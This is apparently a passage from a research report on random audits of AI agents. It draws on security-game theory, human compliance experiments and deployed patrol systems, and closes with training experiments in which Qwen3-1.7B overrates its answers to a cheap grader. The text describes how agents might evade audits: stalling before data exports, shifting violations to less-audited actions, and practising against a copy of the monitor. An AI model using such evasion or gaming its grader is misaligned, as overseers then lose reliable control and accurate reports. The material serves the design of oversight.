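No-regret learning does not require an accurate model of the agent. The overseer sets coverage each round, observes what happens and adjusts. Regret is the difference between the overseer's total payoff and what the best fixed coverage, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved. A method is no-regret if average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Das and colleagues' method for auditing false reports has this property.

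Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, prove such a guarantee for security games. The defender faces a sequence of attackers drawn from k known types, in an order that an opponent chose beforehand, and each attacker best-responds to the current coverage of n targets. If the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, its total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to

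√(T × n² × k × log(nk)).

If it sees only which target was attacked, the bound is proportional to

T^(2/3) × n × k × log^(1/3)(nk).

Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average regret goes to zero, though this may take a long time. With three classes of action and ten types of agent, and ignoring constant factors, the first bound falls below 0.1 per round after about 31,000 rounds, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. The second takes about 92 million rounds. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) improves the first rate to 2√(k/T) for payoffs between 0 and 1, which would reach 0.1 after 4,000 rounds, but its method requires a subroutine that can find the best policy for any known mix of types. These bounds cover the worst case, and learning may be much faster in practice.

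Balcan and colleagues show that without the list of possible types, the defender's regret over T rounds can be at least T/2, whatever method it uses. Their proof uses three targets, with a harmless one in the middle. Each attacker chooses the harmless target only if the defender's coverage lies within a certain interval, and each new interval is a randomly chosen half of the previous one. The defender can only guess which half comes next, so it incurs a loss of 1 in about half the rounds. In hindsight, one fixed coverage lies inside all the intervals and would have incurred no loss. AI agents could pose a similar problem if developers update them often, since a new version may not behave like any type on the list.

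Even with a complete list, the guarantee is weak when a single violation could be catastrophic. Average regret is measured against the full range of payoffs, so when one possible loss is very large, even a small regret can represent a lot of money. If the worst violation would lose $10 million, an average regret of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 amounts to $500,000 per round, or one such violation every 20 rounds. The guarantee is also only that the defender will do nearly as well as the best fixed coverage, which might itself permit some disasters. And the defender learns from attacks, so it has to suffer some before it knows where they fall.

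An and Tambe note that defenders of airports and ports traditionally don't use machine learning to update their strategy, because attacks are so rare, whereas rangers can use data from repeated poaching to improve their patrols. An overseer of AI agents could similarly learn from experience how much audit coverage to give frequent, reversible violations, and use a worst-case method such as maximin to set minimum coverage for catastrophic ones.

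Where learning is suitable, the overseer shouldn't change its policy too quickly. One algorithm that Balcan and colleagues consider keeps the same coverage for long stretches, which gives attackers time to observe it and respond. If the overseer changed the audit rates every day, it might mostly measure how agents behave before they notice the new rates.

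## Experiments with people who may be inspected

Researchers designed COBRA, MATCH and subjective-utility quantal response to cope with human attackers and tested all three on volunteers. Economists have run experiments in laboratories, tax offices and fish markets on whether people obey a rule when they may be inspected.

### How people choose targets

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 178 engineering students, using a computer game modelled on Los Angeles airport. Pirates guarded three of eight doors, and the student chose one door to open. Students started with $8, won or lost 15 cents per point, and took home $13.09 on average. Before choosing, they saw the pirates' positions in zero, five or twenty earlier rounds, or they saw the exact probability that each door was guarded.

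The standard policy, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, did badly even when students could see the exact coverage. In the game where an attacker's small mistakes could harm the defender most, the defender averaged −2.19 points with this policy and −0.33 with one version of COBRA. That version assumed that people lean towards believing every door is equally well guarded, whatever they have seen. Students who saw no earlier rounds chose as if coverage were equal. Against them, COBRA guarded only the few doors it predicted they would pick, and it was the only policy with a positive average score.

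The researchers chose three of their four payoff tables so that small mistakes would hurt the defender. In the mildest of those three, the standard policy beat every other policy when students saw the exact coverage, so COBRA's advantage depends on the game and its settings.

Nguyen and colleagues compared models of how people choose in 11,102 games with 547 people, most of them online workers. They estimated the weights in subjective-utility quantal response from earlier games played by 33 people. On 100 other payoff tables, the model's predictions were statistically consistent with what players did in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the model lowered the figure to 44%.

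They then used the model to set coverage in 22 games. The defender did significantly better than with MATCH in 13 games and worse in one. The researchers had picked games in which the policies differed, so the gap is probably smaller in typical games. The gap also shrank, to five wins against three, when they gave MATCH the same model of choice and tuned its main setting. Much of the improvement therefore came from the more accurate model of how people choose, rather than from the method used to set coverage.

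Even experts did not choose as perfectly as the theory assumes. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 22 games with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts chose somewhat more precisely than the online workers (λ was 0.91 versus 0.77), but the subjective-utility policy still did better against them than the standard policy in every game.

The estimated weights show how people traded the chance of being caught against the punishment. Raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points deterred ordinary players as much as raising its penalty by 6.6 points, on a scale where the largest penalty was 10. For someone who maximizes expected payoff, the figure would be about 2.7 points at a typical target, with coverage of 37.5% and a reward and penalty of 5 each. For the experts, it was an estimated 3.1 points. Ordinary players seem to have given penalties less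 than half the importance that the theory implies, while experts came close to it. Both estimates come from a few dozen people playing for small sums.

A model that predicts choices well may not produce the best coverage, because some prediction errors harm the defender more than others. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reanalysed the data from Nguyen and colleagues with a model trained to maximize the defender's payoff instead of predictive accuracy. This raised the defender's payoff by 33% with eight targets and 20 training games, but the conventional method of training for accuracy did better with fewer than ten training games.

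### What people learn over several rounds

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had online workers play poachers in a park of 25 areas, nine of them patrolled at any time. The players saw the patrol coverage of each area, chose where to set a snare, and returned for four more rounds over the following weeks. After each round, the researchers re-estimated their model of the players and changed the patrols. On average, 38 people per setting completed all five rounds.

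Players changed their behavior depending on whether their last snare had succeeded. Earlier models did badly in the first rounds because players had faced only a narrow range of situations, and more data of the same kind did not help. In a real park, such early losses might be irreversible. A new model called SHARP, which accounts for past success and failure and for similarities between areas, did best in every round. Simple models built for a single attack came next, ahead of more complex models built for repeated attacks.

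One of the errors would have removed all randomness from the patrols. When Kar and colleagues fitted the subjective-utility model to the first round, the weight on coverage came out positive, which implied that poachers preferred heavily patrolled areas. They had actually chosen areas with moderate to very low coverage. The researchers proved that with a positive weight, the model's best policy is a fixed patrol. An overseer who fits a model to limited data on agents' violations could make the same mistake, so it is worth checking that the estimated response to audits has a plausible sign.

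SHARP's solution is to model people as perceiving probabilities in a distorted way. According to prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If so, rare audits would deter people more than their frequency justifies. But *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that its players' distortions contradicted prospect theory, although combining the two models improved predictions. The evidence is too inconsistent for an overseer to count on people exaggerating a small risk.

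### Harsher penalties in the laboratory

In security-game experiments, volunteers play against a computed policy that does not respond to what they do during the round. Inspection-game experiments have people on both sides, so they can test the paradox of penalties. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two such experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig.

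Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another for 30 rounds. Each theft gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. Each potential thief faced an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest, with the order reversed between the two experiments. According to the formulas for the inspection game, the harsher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%.

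When the penalty rose, inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. Under the mild penalty, inspectors checked too rarely, so stealing was profitable and people stole more than half the time. Under the harsh penalty, inspectors checked more often than the 20% rate at which stealing breaks even, and people stole less than half the time. The harsher penalty therefore reduced theft because inspectors did not cut their checks as far as predicted, much as a penalty works when an overseer has committed to an audit rate.

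Theory predicts that if the inspecting authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses, fines for violations improve compliance but bonuses for compliance reduce it, because bonuses make inspection less worthwhile. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) tested this in the laboratory and found that fines deterred violations. In a repeated version by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), employers could reward or punish workers. Rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them at any time, rewards worked better, and employers with access to both mainly used rewards.

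Overseers can also be reluctant to impose severe penalties. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, had volunteers act as judges who received an unreliable signal of whether someone had stolen. Judges punished less often when the fine was large and the signal was poor, because they minded punishing an innocent person far more than letting a thief go. This weakens Becker's case for replacing frequent audits with large penalties. A manager who must choose between withdrawing an AI agent from use and ignoring an ambiguous log might well ignore the log, whereas a milder response would be easier to apply.

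### Clear rules, hidden rules and machine auditors

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) examined how people behave when they do not know how their auditor decides. Each of 170 students in Paderborn drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One student per session won €15 times the number they had reported. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so almost any higher report was a lie.

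A higher report was more likely to trigger a check, and a bigger lie was more likely to reduce the prize. A winner who had drawn a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of receiving €15 instead of €90. The expected prize was therefore €60, twice the €30 for an honest report and more than any smaller lie would bring. The four groups differed in whether a person or a computer program carried out the checks and in whether the students knew the rules, which were the same for every group.

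| Behaviour | Human auditor, clear rules | Machine auditor, clear rules | Human auditor, hidden rules | Machine auditor, hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Moderate lie | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Maximum lie | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |

Whether the auditor was a person or a machine made no significant difference when the rules were clear. Hiding the rules led liars to tell bigger lies, especially to a machine. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the groups, so hiding the rules did not reliably deter students from lying.

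A likely reason is that students who were given clear rules knew that a bigger lie carried a bigger risk, which gave them a reason to lie moderately even though the maximum lie had the highest expected prize. Without that information, a student who had decided to lie had no obvious reason to choose less than the maximum. Protte and Mir Djawadi also suggest that people feel less ashamed of lying to a machine, and that lying under unknown rules may feel more like gambling. An overseer that keeps its exact audit rates secret could still announce that larger violations receive more audits and heavier penalties.

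Each group had only 38 to 48 students, and comparisons of the size of lies used only the 82 students who lied. When a machine did the checking, the difference between clear and hidden rules was very large, but the difference between human and machine checkers under hidden rules only just reached statistical significance. Students who were caught still kept some money, and most knew they would probably not be checked because only one per session won the prize.

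### Raising the audit rate in the field

Field trials test audits on people with more to lose. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction that the central government's audit agency would certainly examine the project, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. Independent engineers later dug samples from the roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The gap between that estimate and the reported spending was 19.2% in the villages told of a certain audit, compared with 27.7% in the others.

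This is strong evidence that audits deter theft, but the reduction was less than a third even though the audit rate rose 25-fold. Even a guaranteed audit may not find proof or lead to punishment. The government auditors mostly reported procedural faults, which seldom support a prosecution. In terms of the condition y × d × p ≥ g, the trial raised the audit rate y almost to its maximum, while the chance of detection d and the penalty p stayed modest.

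Project leaders in the audited villages also found another way to benefit, by giving more of the paid work to family members, which was harder for an auditor to fault than missing gravel. Olken also tested inviting villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average losses.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Taxpayers had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks or other third parties also reported, but on around 40% of the income that they alone reported.

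The following year, the authority sent some taxpayers a letter saying it would certainly audit them, sent others a letter saying it would audit half of their group, and sent the rest no letter. The threats raised self-reported income, and the certain audit had a larger effect than the 50% chance. Earlier audits also raised self-reported income. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits affected income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion left to deter. The Danish result is a reason for an overseer with few audits to obtain independent records wherever possible and to concentrate audits on actions that only the agent reports.

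### Predictable enforcement and displacement

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Randomly chosen police stations either kept their night checkpoint at the best location or rotated it among three locations. The researchers also varied how many nights a week the checkpoints operated. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

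The fixed checkpoints stood where police expected to catch the most drunk drivers, so the rotating ones spent much of their time in places where police expected to catch fewer. The rotating checkpoints still worked better. The researchers' explanation is that drivers learn where fixed checkpoints are and take another road, but can't tell which road is safe when the checkpoints rotate. An overseer that audits only the riskiest class of action can likewise expect agents to shift their misbehaviour to other classes.

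Rotation hides only where the next check will be, and a trial in Chile found that people also adapt to how inspectors check. The country bans the sale of freshly caught hake, a popular fish, every September to let stocks recover, but many market stalls sell it anyway. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2021), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly varied how often inspectors visited markets and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. They sent mystery shoppers to measure illegal sales.

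Predictable visits were less effective than unpredictable ones because sellers could hide the illegal fish in time. Frequent visits were also less effective than the researchers had expected, because sellers learned more from each visit about what an inspector would accept. Some sellers claimed, for example, that they had frozen their hake before the ban, which would have made it legal. A campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake in September also reduced sales. It made violations less profitable and gave sellers no inspection to evade.

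The Chilean result qualifies the usual advice to audit more often when the budget allows. Extra audits increase the risk to an agent that has not adapted, but they also give it more chances to learn the auditor's method. An overseer can reduce this problem by varying the evidence an audit uses as well as the action it examines. For example, a reviewer might check the agent's log in one audit and the mail gateway's records in the next.

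### How far the results carry over to AI agents

Shame and a dislike of lying restrained many of the people in these experiments. About half of the Paderborn students were honest although lying would have doubled their expected prize, and the volunteers in the experiment by Feess and colleagues stole far less often than people who cared only about their payoffs would have. If an AI agent has no such reluctance, the same audit rate will deter it less. Training may make a model reluctant to deceive, but data on students cannot show how reluctant. Village officials and taxpayers also risked money, reputation and perhaps prison, and no penalty for an AI agent clearly corresponds to these.

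People also learn at a different speed from AI agents. Drivers and fish sellers needed time to find out where and how the authorities checked, and rotation works partly because it slows that learning. How quickly AI agents could learn this depends mainly on whether they share a memory. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when a model learns through training, its behaviour changes gradually with each update. A person, by contrast, can change their behaviour as soon as they read a letter from the tax office.

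The choice models describe groups of people, who vary more than copies of one AI model do. Nguyen and colleagues had too little data on each person to estimate individual weights, so they estimated one set for everyone. If the model predicts that 30% of attacks will fall on one target, this may mean that 30% of people always prefer it. Copies of one AI model in the same situation might nearly all choose the same target, so coverage that limits the average loss against a varied group of people could fail badly against the copies.

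These experimenters could not erase what a volunteer had learned, so Kar and colleagues needed new players for every model they tested, and their 20 settings took 46 weeks in total. A developer can reset an AI agent, and so could compare fixed with rotating audits, or clear with hidden rules, much faster. Such tests also need a measure of violations that does not depend on the audits, like the one the mystery shoppers provided. In the fish markets, inspections alone could not have distinguished sellers who hid their fish from sellers who had stopped selling it.

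## Deployed systems for random patrols and inspections

The volunteers who chose between doors guarded by pirates stood in for terrorists at Los Angeles International Airport. Police there were already using ARMOR, software based on a security game, to place their checkpoints. A group led by Milind Tambe, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, built ARMOR and later made similar systems for air marshals, the Coast Guard, fare inspectors and wildlife rangers. These five systems are the best evidence of what happens when an organisation has to run random checks every day, although Tambe's group carried out or reported most of the evaluations itself.

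| System | User | What could be attacked | What the system schedules | Assumed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Airport terminals and the roads into them | Vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols | Several types of attacker, all perfectly rational |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | International flights | Air marshals' tours of flights | A perfectly rational attacker |
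| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Ports and ferries | Boat patrols | An attacker who makes mistakes |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | Train fares | Ticket inspections | Riders who weigh the fare against a possible fine |
| PAWS | Park rangers in Africa and Asia | Wild animals | Ranger patrols | Poachers, modelled from records of their snares |

### How each system works

*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that police began using ARMOR for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. The payoffs came from sessions with security experts and depend on the damage an attacker could do by a given route, the attacker's capability, and the chance that officers would spot the attacker in traffic on that route. The police asked for four types of attacker. ARMOR's solver gives each type a probability, then finds the policy that does best on average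 when every type makes its own best response. In the dog-patrol game, the police had 784 possible assignments, and the solver took less than 80 seconds.

Staff could force a checkpoint at a certain time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. They might do this after a tip or, as Tambe and colleagues mention, when the governor was flying. Even a small override can make the schedule completely predictable. In an example from Pita and colleagues, police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters least. The best policy might choose A and B 70% of the time, and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on C, the checkpoints will always be on A and B. ARMOR warned staff if they forced a very unlikely combination or forbade a very likely one, but let them go ahead.

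The air marshals' system, IRIS, started in October 2009 and had to solve a much larger problem. Tambe (2022) points out in *Game Theory and Security*, a set of lecture slides, that 20 marshals can be assigned to 1,000 flights in about 10^41 ways. Marshals also fly whole tours, such as a return trip to New York, and need time to board and disembark. The algorithm starts with a few complete assignments and finds the best way to randomize among them. It then finds the unused assignment that would improve the result most, adds it, and repeats these steps until no addition helps. In Tambe's example, it reaches the optimum with about 1,000 assignments.

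IRIS calculates each flight's payoffs from attributes such as the number of passengers and the population of the cities it connects, so officials do not have to score thousands of flights one by one.

The Coast Guard first used PROTECT to schedule patrols in Boston in April 2011, then in New York, Los Angeles and other ports. Each schedule sets when a patrol starts, which sites it visits and what the crew does there. PROTECT weights the sites by their value and models the attacker with quantal response, which allows for an attacker who sometimes picks a worse target. A later version covers moving targets, such as the Staten Island ferry.

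Los Angeles trains had no ticket barriers, so sheriff's officers checked the tickets of some of the 300,000 daily riders. One estimate put the revenue lost to fare evasion at $5.6 million a year. The TRUSTS program maximizes total revenue from tickets and fines. Its payoffs are unusually easy to set because the fare and the fine are known. There are too many possible patrol routes to list, so the program calculates how often officers should travel each short stretch of line at each time of day.

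PAWS helps rangers find wire snares spread over a large park. It divides the park into one-kilometre squares and predicts the risk of snares in each square using past patrols, animal density, terrain, and the distance to roads, rivers and villages. It then suggests patrol routes that cover the riskier squares.

In 2012, Tambe and colleagues reported that the deployed systems met every constraint that staff imposed whenever possible. They warned that staff often had too little information to see how much a constraint weakened the schedule.

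### Comparing schedules by calculation

Attacks on airports are too rare to compare schedules by counting attacks. ARMOR's developers therefore first used the game's assumed payoffs to calculate how well each schedule would do. On one Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR gave the police an expected payoff of 1.37, while six teams sent to terminals uniformly at random gave −1.47. If the assumed payoffs are right, weighting the random assignments well helped more than doubling the number of teams would have. The calculation cannot show whether those payoffs are right, or whether ARMOR improved on the police's previous schedules, which were not uniformly random.

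The developers also checked how much the schedule depended on uncertain inputs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) quadrupled the assumed harm to the police from a successful attack. The best policy did not change with one or three checkpoints, and changed only slightly with two. They also varied how an indifferent attacker would choose between targets and found little effect on the police's payoff. Not every game is as stable as ARMOR's. In the earlier example with a payment, a deployment and an export, the overseer's loss more than doubled when the attacker broke a tie unfavourably. Taylor and colleagues caution that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

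Tambe's slides report that PROTECT raised the Coast Guard's expected payoff in Boston by 350% compared with its earlier patrols. This percentage means little, because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. If the developers had added 10 to every payoff, the best schedule would be the same, but a rise from 1 to 4.5 (350%) would become a rise from 11 to 14.5 (32%). The before-and-after patrol records are more informative, since they show that the new patrols were less predictable and went more often to the important sites.

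Simulated attackers provide a slightly more independent test. In *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, a 2014 MIRI interview, Tambe describes a machine-learning program that looked for patterns in a schedule and then chose where to attack. The program did worse against game-theoretic schedules than against schedules made the way people make them. This supports the claim that game-theoretic schedules are hard to predict, at least for the kind of program the developers wrote.

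### Mock attackers and expert opinion

The Coast Guard had a team plan attacks on the port of Boston as an enemy would, before and after it adopted PROTECT. The team concluded that the new patrols deterred attacks better. A mock attack tests the real defences, including any that the model leaves out. But Taylor and colleagues point out that such tests are hard to repeat, that a single one is probably unrepresentative, and that some guards have to know about it in advance for the team's safety. The team's members also risked nothing themselves, so their conclusion about deterrence was a professional judgement about how the patrols would affect a real attacker.

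An assistant chief of the airport police told Congress that the airport was safer than eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR, and a group of Israeli transport-security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. Experts like these would probably notice an obvious flaw, but they knew which system they were judging, and airport officials had chosen to adopt it.

A test on the Los Angeles trains removed that bias. Human schedulers and the program each planned one day of patrols for 90 officers, which took the human schedulers almost a day. Outside evaluators who did not know who had made which plan gave the program's plan significantly higher scores. This is good evidence that the program makes schedules faster and that experts prefer them, but the test did not measure how passengers would respond.

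### What officers and rangers found

In January 2009, police at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops. One vehicle carried 16 handguns, a pistol, four rifles and an assault rifle. These finds do not show what share of potential attackers the police caught, because nobody knows how many weapons got through, and someone with a gun in the car is not necessarily planning an attack. Taylor and colleagues, who acknowledge the first problem, thought the finds suggested that the rate was high.

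Not every additional find can be credited to randomization, either. Before ARMOR, the police ran a single checkpoint that stayed in place all day. Just as ARMOR began to move the checkpoints around, a larger security budget allowed the police to run several at once. More checkpoints would find more guns even on a fixed schedule. Taylor and colleagues suggested comparing the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number stopped by other means, but the airport treated those figures as sensitive.

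The trial of TRUSTS is the strongest field evidence because it compared two policies under the same conditions. Over 21 days of patrols, some officers followed the game-theoretic schedule, while others followed a uniformly random schedule that they could adjust using their own knowledge of where fare evaders were. The officers on the game-theoretic schedule caught significantly more evaders.

The trial measured detection, although TRUSTS is meant to deter fare evasion. If a schedule deterred all evasion, patrols would catch no evaders, so the number caught cannot show which schedule led more people to buy tickets. Riders also had little time to notice a change in the patrols. To measure deterrence, the researchers would have needed an independent count of evasion.

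In a separate two-day trial aimed at theft, two teams of two officers patrolled seven stations each. The model gave high coverage to the two stations with the most crime and to the stations next to them, because thieves might move one stop along to avoid the police. An and Tambe report that the officers wrote five citations and made two arrests. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows only that officers could follow the schedule.

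Snares are better evidence than arrests in one respect, because they stay in the ground and rangers can count them. The first test of PAWS sent rangers to two areas of nine square kilometres they had seldom patrolled. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. In later tests, rangers spent six months in 24 areas in each of three parks, two in Uganda and one in Cambodia. They found more snares per square kilometre patrolled where PAWS had predicted a high risk. This is convincing evidence for the predictions, because counting snares per square kilometre patrolled rules out extra patrols as the explanation.

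Rangers at Srepok in Cambodia removed 101 snares a month in 2018 and 521 a month in 2019, when they were using PAWS. Removing snares protects animals whatever the reason for the increase. These figures are the most striking, but they are weaker evidence that PAWS helped rangers search in better places, because the rangers may also have patrolled more, or the poachers may have set more snares.

### The claim of $100 million in savings

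Harvard's Mittal South Asia Institute (2022) credits Tambe's research on security games with saving US agencies more than $100 million, but gives no source. Wikipedia's *Milind Tambe* makes the same claim in almost the same words and cites a 2020 article on the costs and benefits of homeland security research. That article applies its method to ten Coast Guard projects, so it can hardly support a total for several agencies.

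The figures probably come from a wider set of studies in which CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, estimated the benefits and costs of 25 homeland security projects. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) lists the results.

| System | Cost | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
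| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

The three net benefits total about $594 million, well over the figure in the claim, but 89% of that comes from IRIS, the air marshal system. The other two total $64 million, so the claim depends on the IRIS estimate. Calling the whole sum savings is also misleading. The ARMOR study estimated cost savings, but the PROTECT study estimated the value of making ports less vulnerable, which is not money the Coast Guard saved.

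*Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), which analyses the airport and air marshal projects, explains how economists can estimate such benefits without knowing how many attacks a system prevents. If they assume rational behaviour, they can value a relative improvement in security even when its absolute level is unknown. Presumably, they assume that the government already spends a sensible amount on security, so a system that provides more security per dollar is worth a share of that spending. If the government spends too much on air marshals, the estimate for IRIS is also too high. The analysis reports large uncertainty about how much the systems reduced risk.

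CREATE also had an interest in the result, since it had funded research on ARMOR. It found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects it had selected. The systems were cheap to develop, so they may well have been worth the money even if the estimates are several times too high. But the estimates are not evidence that random patrols deterred anyone.

### Lessons from daily use

Before ARMOR, the airport's single checkpoint moved between locations in a fixed, repeating order. An observer who worked out the order could have predicted where the checkpoint would be on any later date. The order also ignored which roads led to the most valuable targets. Replacing this routine is probably ARMOR's clearest achievement, and anyone can verify it by comparing the two schedules, without data on attacks.

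Officers accepted the program's decisions more readily when it left some decisions to them. Dog handlers disliked the first patrol schedules, which were very detailed, and preferred a broader schedule that let them respond to events in the terminal. Taylor and colleagues report that the police could override ARMOR's schedules but did not, and interpret this as a sign of confidence. The police may also have found accepting the schedule less work than changing it.

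Lost travellers stopped officers on the trains to ask for directions, and an arrest could take an officer off patrol. Once an officer missed a train, the rest of the day's schedule no longer worked. Tambe's group responded with an algorithm that plans for interruptions and put the schedules on smartphones, which gave officers a new route whenever they fell behind.

PAWS required a larger change because poachers plan less carefully than the terrorists in the original model and leave more evidence. Its developers therefore stopped assuming perfectly rational opponents and learned from past patrols how poachers behave.

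The records could have misled the model because rangers find snares only where they walk, and they miss some even there. A square with no recorded snares might be safe, or rangers might hardly have visited it. A model that treated every unvisited square as safe would keep sending rangers back to the places they already knew. To deal with this, PAWS combines several classifiers trained on records filtered by how much patrolling each square had received.

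After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Tambe's group developed an algorithm that could place 15 checkpoints on a network of 20,000 roads in under 20 minutes. The group presented it at India's national police academy, but a good algorithm was not enough to win over the police. In his slides, Tambe gives the lesson as "no ability to build up trust", because the researchers had not spent time working alongside the police. For ARMOR and IRIS, by contrast, the agencies and researchers spent six months on evaluation.

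It is hard to tell from outside how long these systems stayed in use. Tambe's slides from October 2022 date PROTECT to 2011–2017. They give no end date for IRIS ("2009–") or ARMOR, but that is weak evidence that agencies still use them. TRUSTS is known mainly from its trials. PAWS seems the most likely to still be in use, because its developers built it into SMART, software that rangers use to record their patrols. SMART makes PAWS available to about 800 parks, though not all of them necessarily use it.

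### From patrols to AI agents

IRIS handled thousands of flights a day, about as many as the 10,000 daily actions in the example of a company with AI agents, so the number of decisions is not an obstacle. The company's problem is also easier if each audit covers one action, because the program then has no tours to plan. An agent that can violate a rule thousands of times is more like a fare evader or a poacher than a terrorist, so TRUSTS and PAWS are better guides for most audits than ARMOR. ARMOR is more relevant to the few actions where a single violation would be a catastrophe.

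A company can calculate its coverage once a day and make the random draw for each action in a fraction of a second, so it matters less than it seems that AI agents act much faster than people can travel through an airport. The airport police could approve individual draws, but a company's staff would struggle to do so at that speed. They would do better to change the coverage of a whole class of actions, with a minimum that they cannot override, so that nobody accidentally makes the policy predictable, as in the example with roads A, B and C.

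Audits of agents will also be interrupted. If a reviewer spends all afternoon on one long log, the remaining audits for that day may never happen. Suppose the company selects 20% of data exports for audit, but reviewers give up on half of the selected exports that come at the end of long sessions. Only 10% of those late exports are then audited, so an agent could halve its chance of being audited by working slowly before it exports anything. As with the trains, the company could use software to reassign unfinished audits at once.

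Some payoffs are easier to set for AI agents. A company usually knows how much money an improper payment would lose, just as the train operator knows its fare. The agent's own payoffs are harder to estimate than a passenger's, because no one knows how much a fine matters to it. The airport police had to guess what terrorists wanted, but a company can learn from its agents' past violations, as PAWS does from snares. Like PAWS, though, it will have no record of the violations no one found. If it trains a model on audit findings and counts every unaudited action as clean, the model will recommend fewer audits wherever there have been few so far.

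The main advantage of auditing AI agents over patrolling an airport is that the overseer can often find out later what it missed. Taylor and colleagues note a similar difference between airport security and fraud detection. Fraud is common, investigators can often recognize their mistakes afterwards, and a bank can test several detection methods on the same transactions. An airport may never learn that someone brought a gun in by an unguarded road. A company that stores its agents' logs can audit a random sample of the actions it let through, as long as the agents cannot alter those logs.

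The company could also try two audit policies on similar groups of agents and measure violations with random audits that the agents cannot detect. Distinguishing a violation rate of 2% from 1% would usually take about 2,300 random audits per group, or about seven weeks if the company did 100 audits a day and used them all for the trial. If violations were as rare as in the earlier example, at 0.1% of actions, and one policy halved them, the trial would take more than two and a half years. The overseer would therefore know little more about the rarest and most serious violations than the airport police do.

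Taylor and colleagues count it as a success for ARMOR if an attacker gives up on Los Angeles and attacks somewhere else. A company can't count it as a success when an agent shifts its violations from payments to data exports, because the company owns both. It should therefore measure violations across all classes of action, including those where it has not increased coverage.

Finally, an attacker may be able to practise against a copy of the system. A terrorist could watch the airport's checkpoints but could not attack them repeatedly to see what worked. Someone with access to the same AI model and monitor could do this privately, and training with audits gives the model itself a kind of practice. Random selection should remain effective, since the attacker in a security game is already assumed to know the coverage. For that reason, ARMOR's developers were content for it to appear on television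 and in newspapers. But practice can reveal which violations an auditor fails to recognize, and choosing actions at random doesn't correct that. The deployed patrol systems offer little guidance on this problem, because the chance that a patrol stops an attacker is an input to their models.

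## Experiments with AI models under audit

Audits can change an AI model's behaviour both during and after training. During training, a failed audit lowers the model's reward, which changes its weights even if the model has no information about audits. After training, the weights stay fixed, so audits can influence the model only through what people tell it about them or what it infers while it works.

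### Rare, frequent and targeted audits in training

If only the product of probability and penalty matters, as Becker's tradeoff implies, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 should deter as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, tiny by current standards. At each of 600 training steps, the model wrote 512 answers to ordinary user requests and a cheap automatic grader scored them. As described earlier, answers randomly selected for audit received a more trustworthy grader's score, minus a fine for overrating beyond a tolerance.

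The researchers ran most policies three times with different random seeds. Two other AI models compared the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after this training. The win rate in the table is how often they preferred the later answers. The last column gives the share of the gain in the cheap grader's score that did not appear in the trustworthy grader's score. It is negative where the trustworthy grader's score rose more.

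| Policy | Answers audited | Fine | Win rate | Unconfirmed share of score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | none | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
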